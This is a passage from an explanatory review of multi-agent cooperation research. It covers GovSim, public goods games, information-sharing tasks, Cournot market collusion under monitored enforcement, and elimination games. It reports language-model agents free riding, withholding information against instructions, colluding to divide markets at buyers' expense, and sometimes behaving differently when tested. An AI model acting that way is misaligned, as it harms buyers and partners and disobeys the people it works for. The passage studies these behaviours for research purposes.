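Tewolde plans to test whether the mechanisms still work against deceptive partners and agents optimised to exploit others. Tewolde will also test whether they help agents collude against outsiders, as sellers can against buyers. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) has begun similar work in a simulated marketplace, where the mechanisms include sanctions and courts, and language models act as attackers.

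Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", based on the documents in which AI companies describe their models. A card would set out what a mechanism requires, what theory guarantees, which version researchers tested, and how it performed and failed. A designer could then see, for example, that a contract needs someone who can observe the agents' actions and collect the payments, while repeated play needs only agents that are likely to meet again.

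## Do more capable agents cooperate more?

The experiments with contracts and mediators changed the rules and kept the models the same. Other experiments compare different models under fixed rules, and their results seem to conflict. In one well-known game, only the strongest models of 2024 preserved a shared resource. In other games, models that reason at length contributed less than older ones, or withheld information they could have shared without losing anything.

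### A fishery that stronger models preserved

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five copies of the same model share a fishing lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. Two other versions have the same mathematics but involve sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

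Each agent can take 10 tons a month without shrinking the stock, or 120 tons over the simulation's 12 months. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons in total. Restraint is therefore in everyone's long-term interest, but an agent can still gain by taking a little extra. Suppose one takes 15 tons while the others take 10. The lake recovers only to 90 tons, and to refill it the group must catch 40 tons the next month instead of 50. If they share this cut equally, each gives up 2 tons, which leaves the agent that overfished 3 tons ahead and each of the others 2 tons behind.

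The instructions explained how the resource grows but encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. Each model played 15 times, five in each version.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen 72B | none | 1.0 to 1.8 |

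Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. They gave the models separate problems, such as working out how much the group could safely catch, and the models that solved more of them also kept the resource alive for longer. But stronger models improve in other ways too, so this correlation doesn't show that foresight made the difference. In a more direct test, the researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the sustainable amount and warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Average survival rose by four months. The gain could come from having some of the arithmetic done already, or from being prompted to consider the moral question "What if everybody did that?"

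*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted the full year, as did the newer DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. With the added sentence, GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months and caught the maximum. Survival is only a partial measure of success, since GPT-4o agents without the sentence fished so cautiously that each caught only 71 of the possible 120 tons.

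Curvo and colleagues also replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates had to make some sacrifice to clear. The mathematics stayed the same, but eight of the eleven models lasted 12 months in every run, compared with three of them in the fishery. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini all succeeded without any hint, so poor foresight can't fully explain why they failed with the fish. Some agents discussed a rota for cleaning, which none had done for fishing, and they may have picked up the idea from text about household chores.

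Stronger models can sometimes make up for a weaker one. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent kept the lake from collapsing for 12 months. GPT-4o-mini overfished at first, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted. With two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed almost at once. But even a large majority of capable agents did not guarantee success, since four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

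One GovSim test changed an agent's disposition while keeping its capability the same. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish a norm for three months, then added a fifth GPT-4o agent instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that survived fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Reasoning models that free ride

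Restraint in the fishery benefits an agent over time, but in a public goods game without sanctions, a self-interested agent does best by contributing nothing. Some reasoning models did worse than older models in such a game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds without talking, under the same payoff rules and with 20 tokens each to contribute per round. If nobody punishes, an agent earns 52 tokens a round when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

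| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
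| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four models don't produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and their groups settled into steady or rising cooperation. The other entries are reasoning models. Among these, o1-mini's contributions declined to zero, while o3-mini with low or medium effort stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened. Contributions by o1-preview, and by o3-mini with high effort, swung up and down.

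Free riding was heavy in the two o1 models but rare in o3-mini at low and medium effort. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each played only once. Comparing groups of models also mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference in how companies built them. The three effort settings of o3-mini vary reasoning within one model. As effort rose, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its earnings fell. Contributions of 12.6 would have left each agent with about 47.5 tokens if nobody had punished, so punishment at high effort destroyed roughly 10 tokens per agent per round, leaving the group with less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

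The agents' stated reasons differed too. One o1-mini agent correctly wrote that, without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. A Llama agent wrote that it hoped a large contribution would influence the others. GPT-4o was used to sort these explanations, and it found arguments for cooperation far more often in groups where contributions rose, and appeals to Nash equilibrium more often in groups where they fell. All the models rewarded others more often than they punished them, while people in the original experiment did the opposite.

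### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gave ten instances of a model different pieces of information and tasks that required four pieces each. The agents were instructed to maximise the group's revenue, and could request pieces, send copies to others, and submit finished tasks. Withholding a piece went against these instructions and saved the agent nothing, whereas free riding at least saves an agent its tokens. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

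To separate inability from unwillingness, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software sends every useful request, an agent mainly has to decide whether to answer, so a low score suggests unwillingness. A low score suggests incompetence when software answers every request, because the agent only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its work. The researchers then tested two remedies without any automation. One added an explicit protocol to the prompt, telling agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit at once. The other gave agents a bonus worth 10% of a task's value for each piece they sent. In the table, the first three columns of numbers give tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total. The last two give the percentage change in tasks completed.

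| Model | No automation | Requests automated | Answers automated | Change with protocol | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +2 | +1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | +6 | −5 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +25 | +20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +78 | +47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +99 | +75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +21 | +10 |
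| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +83 | +191 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +64 | +20 |

Across the eight models, the number of completed tasks barely correlated with general capability, as measured by public leaderboard ratings. The clearest case of unwillingness to cooperate was o3, which completed 95% of the possible tasks when software shared the information and 17% when it had to share the information itself. The reason appears in its private notes, 39% of which mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. It described pieces of information as bargaining chips, although the game had no market.

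The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Automating its requests should have made its work easier, but its output fell from 50% to 17%. The automation must therefore have changed something else, perhaps by flooding agents with messages. Without automation, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests and almost never mentioned withholding in its notes.

The figures only loosely support the paper's view that protocols address incompetence and bonuses address unwillingness. GPT-5-mini, which the paper classes as unwilling, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, as did every other model except o3. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of what the simple program achieved, even though sharing now both benefited o3 and followed its instructions.

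### Contributions that ignore the stakes

Models can also cooperate when there is no reason to. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game designed to resemble climate policy. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps their remaining units. Otherwise, they all lose them with probability *p*.

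An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units and leaves 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk. That is 40 units at zero risk, 36 at 10% and 4 at 90%. The group should therefore ignore the target when the risk is below one half and contribute exactly enough to reach it when the risk is above one half.

Six copies of each model played at eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. The last column compares their expected earnings with the best possible.

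| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Earnings lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Every model except Grok contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero, and only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing when there was no risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target half the time at a risk of 90% and never at 10%. Grok's groups always reached the target, but they kept contributing long afterward. Qwen's groups almost always missed it because most of the agents contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last.

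The original prompt didn't give players a goal, so Huynh and colleagues tried a more neutrally worded prompt stating that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions under the new prompt.

| Risk | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| 10% | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
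| 90% | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

When given a stated goal, most of the models stopped contributing at zero risk, so their earlier contributions at that level did not reflect a firm commitment to giving. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and a full share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini still contributed at 10% risk. When asked separately during games with the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna could usually say which plan had the higher average payoff at a given risk, but they contributed almost the same amount whatever the answer.

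The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, though rarely in the best way. When five scripted partners always contributed nothing, the target was out of reach, and when they always contributed 4, they reached it without the model's help. The best response in both cases is to contribute nothing. No model did so consistently, but Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped, or nearly stopped, once further contributions couldn't affect the outcome. Qwen and Grok kept contributing, wasting between 8 and 16 units per game. The models weren't shown the running total, so some of the waste may come from addition mistakes.

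When a group aims for exactly 120, one member giving too little can make it miss the target. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 of their games across three levels of risk, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30. Within a group, the member that contributes least earns most. So when Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that copied whichever model earned more, Qwen did best and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk.

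### Small models that form factions

Agents competing for a scarce resource can also do badly because too many make the same choice at once. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only some of them, like cars choosing whether to drive to a charging station. The agents ran on versions of GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which are tiny by current standards. Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent numbers. Software turned the prediction into a probability of using the resource, and a random draw determined whether the agent used it.

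Johnson added differences between models, then learning from rewards, then a mechanism that let agents join others with a similar tendency to follow or oppose their model's prediction. With this mechanism, the seven agents usually split into two factions of three and one loner. When the resource had room for only two agents, factions lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points compared with learning alone, because they prevented larger herds. With more room, factions made overload slightly more common. The added mechanism produced the factions, so the experiment doesn't show that language models form them unprompted.

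The title's claim about intelligence is based on a comparison in which, under scarcity, the simplest agents caused the least overload. Those agents did not use a language model's prediction. Each used the resource with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents, which is information the other agents never received. With room for two out of seven, they overload it about 32% of the time, while a rota would never overload it.

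The scoring also favoured overload when the resource was scarce. Agents that used the resource gained a point if it had enough room and lost one if it didn't, and agents that held back scored the reverse. With room for two, at most two agents can win without an overload, but if three try to use it, the four that hold back win. With room for five, avoiding overload produces more winners. With room for three, the maximum number of winners is the same either way, and this is close to the point where Johnson found that learning and diversity began to help. The agents may therefore have overloaded the scarce resource partly because the scoring rewarded it.

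### When the best choice is to cooperate

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if capability mainly helps an agent find the best choice for itself, while the rules determine whether that choice is cooperation. In the fishery, collapse hurts everyone, and stronger models avoided it more often. In a public goods game without sanctions, an agent earns more by free riding, as o1-mini worked out. Defection also earns an agent more in CoopEval's single-shot games, and nearly all the models chose it. On this account, a more capable model should cooperate more under some rules and less under others.

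The account explains o3 less well, because o3 withheld information even though it could do the work and had instructions to help the group. The account also assumes that agents act on what they know, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often identified the plan with the higher average payoff and still contributed their usual share. When a prompt doesn't state a goal, as in the public goods game with sanctions, there is no best choice until the agent adopts an aim of its own. In that game, the older models seemed to favour the group, while o1-mini seemed to favour itself. The rules did not create this difference in disposition, and greater capability would not necessarily remove it.

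### Are simple dilemmas good evidence?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that experiments like these can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. Simple games leave out too much, while complicated ones make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Models may have seen the classic games in training, and small changes in wording can change what they do. Current agents also don't pursue goals very consistently, so they may cooperate only because they miss opportunities to exploit others that a later, more strategic model might take. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

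The foundation proposes studying properties of agents instead, such as altruism, spite, keeping promises even when doing so is against their interests, or willingness to punish people who break norms. Researchers would measure how each property affects groups and, separately, how strongly a given agent has it. They could test one property in many tasks, which makes it easier to rule out the effects of wording. The foundation admits that the results could depend heavily on how researchers define the properties. It still considers simulated dilemmas useful for checking whether agents with known properties behave as predicted.

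Researchers who run such games have given reasons for keeping them simple, though not in reply to the foundation. Piatti and colleagues argue that simple scenarios let researchers study cooperation more systematically, and that GovSim was already hard enough for the models of its time. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* treats its setting, where agents lose nothing by helping, as a lower bound, because agents that fail to help there will probably do worse where helping requires a sacrifice. That inference is open to doubt, because o3 seems to have treated the exchange as a negotiation and might not do so in an ordinary office task. Huynh and colleagues agree with part of the criticism. They advise against treating success among copies of one model as evidence of strategic skill, and recommend varying the incentives and the partners.

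The two approaches overlap more than the foundation's argument suggests. Automating one side of an exchange isolates an agent's willingness to answer a request, and varying the risk from zero upwards tests whether the agent responds to incentives. The version of GovSim about rubbish supports the foundation's concern about wording, since changing the story but not the mathematics changed the results for five of eleven models.

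The evidence also comes mostly from older or cheaper models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses GovSim, tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The newest models covered here are the five that Huynh and colleagues chose as plausible candidates for running many agents at once, and the Qwen and Grok versions they used did not have extended reasoning. None of these experiments tested the flagship models of late 2026.

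## When do better rules beat a stronger model?

Someone whose agents perform badly can pay for a stronger model or change the rules the current one works under. Han compared these options on the same tasks in a series of experiments. In the main comparisons, copies of Llama 3.1 8B worked under a set of rules, while copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large, worked without them.

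Han's rules determine what information each agent sees, which reports the group accepts, how the shared record stays up to date, and what form that record takes when it reaches the agent that makes the final decision. In most of the tasks, all the agents want the right answer, so the rules only have to fix poor communication.

### Clues split among agents

One task is a puzzle with 12 possible answers, A to L, and 16 cards that each give one clue, such as "the answer is neither K nor E." Several workers each see a few cards and copy them into a standard form. A program checks every copy against the card the worker saw and enters the valid ones in a shared table. A final agent uses the table to pick an answer. Its accuracy rose as it received more of the decisive clues.

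| Workers and cards | Decisive clues in the table | Puzzles where the table leaves one answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 workers, 2 cards each | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| 3 workers, 4 cards each | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 4 workers, 4 cards each, no repeats | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the rules, the small model beat the 70B model by 58 percentage points over 50 versions of the puzzle (95% interval: 44 to 72). Both systems had the same cards and called their model five times per puzzle, but better reasoning can't recover a clue that never reaches the agent that answers. Groups of people have the same problem. A review of 65 studies, which Han cites, found that groups talk more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows. When the decisive facts are spread among the members, groups are far less likely to find the answer than groups whose members each have all the facts.

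This comparison leaves out the 70B model under the rules. The small model was already right every time with the complete table, so a larger one could not have done better. Han concludes only that the rules helped by changing what the final agent could see, not that small models are better than large ones.

### False and repeated reports

In a second task, invalid records enter the common pool. Agents that reasoned repeatedly over the unfiltered pool never found the right answer, while agents whose rules checked each record first always did. In a third task, several reports repeat the same wrong clue. Voting and debate don't help much because copies of one error look like independent support. With a rule that checks each claim against the original record, the small model was 68 points ahead of the 70B model (interval 55 to 81).

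Han's control with a broken signal shows how much of a gain comes from the extra steps in the workflow. Suppose accuracy is 40% without a rule, 90% with it, and 50% when its signal is broken. Of the 50 points the rule adds, 10 come from the extra steps and 40 from the signal.

In one version of this control, a single report in a transcript was altered to reverse one of the clues while keeping the correct format. A format check accepted the report, but a check against the original record removed it. Accuracy was 50 percentage points higher with the second check, although the same agent gave the answers. It was then within 7 points of the accuracy for a transcript without the false report, a difference that could be due to chance.

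Some rules helped much less. One kept a shared record current by replacing old observations with newer ones. Compared with a broken version, it added 15 points with both Qwen 9B and Mistral 24B, and 30 points with Qwen 235B. Only the 30-point gain was clearly above zero.

### An audit compared with better information

Agents' interests conflict in one of Han's simulations. Each agent gets a private signal about the right choice, but some may instead report an option that benefits them. An audit inspects some reports, and a sanction later penalizes false ones. The agents are simple programs, not language models. Their "capability" refers to the quality of their private signals rather than their skill at reasoning.

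With capability at 0.55 and no audit, the group chose correctly 26.5% of the time. Auditing 10% of reports raised this to 53.5%, a gain of 27 points, and cut the rate at which private interests captured the decision from 67.6% to 39.8%. Improving the signals instead, by raising capability to 0.65 without an audit, raised the rate of correct choices to 40%, a gain of 13.5 points. A larger improvement in the signals might have reversed the order, and a fair comparison would also need to include what each change costs.

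The audit worked only when an inspector could tell whether a report was false. When no report could be checked, all four levels of sanction produced no gain, as the deterrence condition for the robots in the tunnel implies. The gain was exactly zero because Han used the same random draws with and without sanctions.

Han then had language models make the final choice from the simulated agents' reports. Auditing 25% of the reports raised accuracy from 46.7% to 80.0%. Rearranging the accepted reports into a tidier public record made no detectable difference, so the gain came from better evidence.

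When Llama and Mistral models wrote the reports, they were honest in all 2,400 decisions, even when they could have gained by lying. Han stopped the test there and so has no evidence about how audits affect language models that do lie. This honesty may not extend to other models or tasks, since the models in the catering experiment often broke their contracts.

### When a capable model makes the rule unnecessary

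A strong enough model can sometimes manage without a rule. Han gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the raw records in three tasks: keeping track of changing facts, deciding which expert to trust, and handling reports from agents with something to gain. Working rules helped DeepSeek much more than broken ones did. They helped Gemini less, and they helped Claude no more than broken rules did in any of the three tasks. Han explains this as substitution, because Claude could extract the same information from the raw records without help.

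Each combination of model and task had only ten matched runs, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. The three tasks also did not include the split clues or the repeated false claim, where the small model had its large leads over Llama 70B. Claude might have found the repeated claim suspicious if it had the original records, but it could not have deduced the contents of a card that no agent showed it.

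Learned components can replace hand-written rules too. In a test with 300 questions whose answers depend on several passages of text, a rule that followed links between names found 13.5 points more of the necessary passages than a keyword search, and a trained ranking model found 7 points more than the rule. Finding more passages didn't clearly lead to better answers, though. The rule led to 7.9 points more correct answers than keyword search, with an interval from −14 to 30. Given the same passages, the agent's answers were 6.7 points less accurate when it saw them as a network of links than when it saw them in order.

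Based on these cases, Han advises buying a stronger model when it can do the missing step itself. If the failure remains after an upgrade, better rules are the right choice, provided they rely on something that someone can check. If the agent has the right evidence but can't use it, the designer should present the evidence differently.

This is a sensible way to diagnose a failing system, but the evidence for it is still thin. Han's paper is a preprint by a single author, most of the tasks are artificial, and Llama 3.3 70B is far behind the strongest models of 2026. Giving systems the same number of calls also doesn't make their costs equal, because a call to a large model costs more and someone has to build and maintain the checks. Above all, most of the results concern agents that fail to share what they know, and are weak evidence about agents that would rather not cooperate.

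### Two firms that divide a market

Conflicting interests are central to an experiment on collusion by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*. Language models run two firms that sell the same two products, A and B. In each round, the firms choose how much of each product to make, without talking to each other. This is a Cournot market, in which firms compete through quantities and prices adjust until everything sells. If the firms together make *Q* units of a product, its price is

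100 − *Q*/2

Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2's costs are reversed. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both prices are then about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round.

The firms can earn more by dividing the market, so that firm 1 sells only A and firm 2 sells only B. Each then makes 60 units, sells them at $70 and earns $1,800. This cooperation poses a dilemma, because either firm could raise its profit to $2,000 by also making 20 units of the other's product. Buyers lose about $444 on each product, while the firms gain only about $356.

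Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three versions of this market. In the first, the firms only tried to maximise their profits. In the second, the prompt also contained a rule that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but breaking the rule had no consequences. In the third, a program enforced the rules by monitoring the public sales figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing their output together. It responded first with a warning, then with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (at least $200), and finally with temporary exclusion from the market. Each round, the firms saw their own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover. Good behaviour could earn credits that reduced later penalties.

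The fines were large enough to deter a self-interested firm, provided the program detected collusion often enough. Even at the lowest rate, a firm with a profit of $1,800 would lose $630, more than the $356 it gains by dividing the market.

The researchers ran each version 90 times and scored each run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the Nash equilibrium. Dominance is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.54 in equilibrium and 1 when the firms divide the market completely. That is an 86% increase, and any increase above 80% counts as severe.

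| Version | Average score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written rule | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced rule | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written rule made little difference on average, but it seems to have affected the models differently. Grok-4 Fast's average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score for all three models tested and for all three pairs of different models. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and excluded firms 12 times, so enforcement didn't work by threat alone. At least one firm received a warning or a penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

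### Did enforcement make the market more competitive?

The program monitors largely the same figures that determine the collusion score, and its notices tell firms to diversify. Firms can therefore improve their scores without lowering prices. Suppose each firm makes 30 units of both products. Total output is the same as when they divide the market, so both prices stay at $70, and each firm earns $1,500, more than in the Nash equilibrium. Yet the score is 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates. (The program might still react, because it also looks for firms whose quantities stay close together.)

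Total profits fell from $79,829 per run without a rule to $66,815 with enforcement. But fines also reduce profits, so the drop doesn't show how much buyers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties. Firms under the enforced rule received a new notice with specific advice every round, while firms under the written rule saw the same general text each time. A control like Han's would help, for example one that sent the same notices and imposed the same number of fines but chose the rounds at random. If collusion fell just as much, then tying punishment to conduct did not cause the improvement.

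Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test whether a stronger model would have reduced collusion as much as enforcement did, so their results allow only a limited comparison between rules and models. Without a rule, the average scores of the six models and pairs ranged from 2.80 to 3.60, a difference of 0.80. Enforcement lowered the scores by 0.86 to 1.73, so it always had a larger effect than changing the model. But the three models tested were all fast, inexpensive and similar in ability, which makes the choice of model look unimportant. A stronger model might not have helped anyway, since a firm told to maximise profit could use the extra ability to collude better.

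### Reviews, payments and names in a code market

*House Rules*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines several market rules in Game of Agents, where language models play in a poker tournament with skill ratings, trade code in a marketplace and talk in a public chat. The experimenters keep the task the same and change how they score agents, whether buyers can read reviews, who pays for purchases and what agents can see about each other.

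All the agents in the following comparison had the same cooperative prompt.

| Public reviews | Payment | Purchases in three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Buyer pays seller | 12.2 |
| No | Buyer pays seller | 2.5 |
| Yes | No cost to the buyer | 32.0 |

Reviews give buyers some idea of whether a piece of code is any good, and without them trade fell by about 80%. Trade rose when buyers no longer had to pay, but the extra purchases may not have been worth much, since buyers could take code whether or not they thought it was useful. The number of purchases therefore shows how strongly the rules changed behaviour, but not whether the agents as a group were better off.

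When agents were scored by their final placement, 19 of 291 cases showed a pattern called extreme laddering, about 25 times as many as when the researchers shuffled the outcomes within each game. This comparison makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it may not rule out differences in skill, because shuffling removes those too.

When agents could see which model family the others belonged to, one agent invited others from its own family to coordinate, but none replied. This suggests that showing model families can help agents identify potential partners for collusion, but we can't tell from one failed attempt how often they would collude. Another rule evened out the ratings, and its effect depended on the mix of agents.

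The main results of *House Rules* do not include a comparison with a stronger model. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* does not compare models either, since every agent in its marketplace runs on DeepSeek-V3. Chupilkin's trading experiment varied both rules and models, but a trade in that market benefits both sides.

### Varying rules and models when interests conflict

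Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested five rules with seven models in a game where agents can gain at each other's expense. Three agents with unequal wealth have three rounds to raise a set sum together. Each is told to survive and become the richest. If the fund is still short after the last round, all remaining agents are eliminated. The rules differ in who is eliminated after an earlier round fails: nobody, a random agent, an agent chosen by vote, the poorest, or the richest. An eliminated agent takes its remaining wealth with it.

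Chen ran 33,924 games with many different wealth distributions and target sums. The group always had enough to reach the target, so everyone could have survived. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated.

| Model | Nobody | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 | 14 |
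| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 | 34 |
| Average | 9 | 19 | 33 | 36 | 32 | 26 |

Changing the rule moved a given model's result by 22 to 58 points, while changing the model under a given rule moved it by 31 to 68. If the variation among the 35 cells is split the same way as for Chupilkin's market, the rules account for about 27%, the models for 38% and their interaction for the remaining third. Chen did not make this calculation, and the shares would change with other rules or models. But the large effect of the models makes it hard to argue that rules generally matter more when interests conflict.

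Upgrading to a newer model mostly made outcomes worse. Replacing GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.1 raised eliminations under all five rules, including from 8% to 76% when the agents voted. In the Claude family, the newer model did worse under four rules and no better under the fifth. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with Gemini 3 Pro cut eliminations from 30% to 9% when the richest agent had to leave, but raised them from 0% to 41% when nobody left before the end. That last rule was the safest for the other six models, so someone who had chosen it for Flash-Lite would have to choose again after the upgrade.

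More reasoning can also reduce cooperation within a single model. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points, an effect as large as that of changing the incentives.

Chen also compared changing what GPT-5.1 knew about the rules with changing its goal, using a smaller set of 17 situations. When agents were told to become the richest and knew that the poorest agent would leave, a poorest agent was out by the end of 87% of three-round games. Giving the agents a cooperative goal instead lowered this to 68%. Keeping the competitive goal but not revealing who would leave lowered it to 65%.

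Hiding the target worked much better in games with a single round, where the rate fell from 81% to 22%. Chen concludes that naming the target drives the behaviour, because the payoffs were the same in both versions. But agents can't plan for an elimination if they don't know who will leave, so the result may only show that they respond to the incentives they know about. In the longer games, agents could work out the hidden rule by watching who left first, and they did so in 65% of the reasoning that Chen examined after a first elimination.

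## What happens where the rules cannot reach?

In Han's simulation, sanctions achieved nothing when inspectors could not tell which reports were false. Contracts have the same weakness. Suppose Ann's and Ben's firms agree to build software together, and each assigns an AI agent to its half of the work. The contract can depend only on what the firms can foresee, observe and prove. They may not foresee that a new law will force a redesign halfway through. Ann may not be able to observe how thoroughly Ben's agent tests its code. Even if she notices careless work, she may not be able to prove it in court.

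Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover everything that might happen. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of such contracts in the 1980s and 1990s, and Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Bengt Holmström, who studied how to reward people whose effort is hidden. According to *Popular information* (2016), a page on the Nobel Prize's website, contracts help people to be cooperative and trusting when they otherwise might not be. But an incomplete contract still has to settle who decides when something happens that it doesn't mention. Vaitilingam (2016) reports in *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics* that the chair of the prize committee credited the two laureates with tools for analysing how contracts allocate control, property and decision rights, as well as money.

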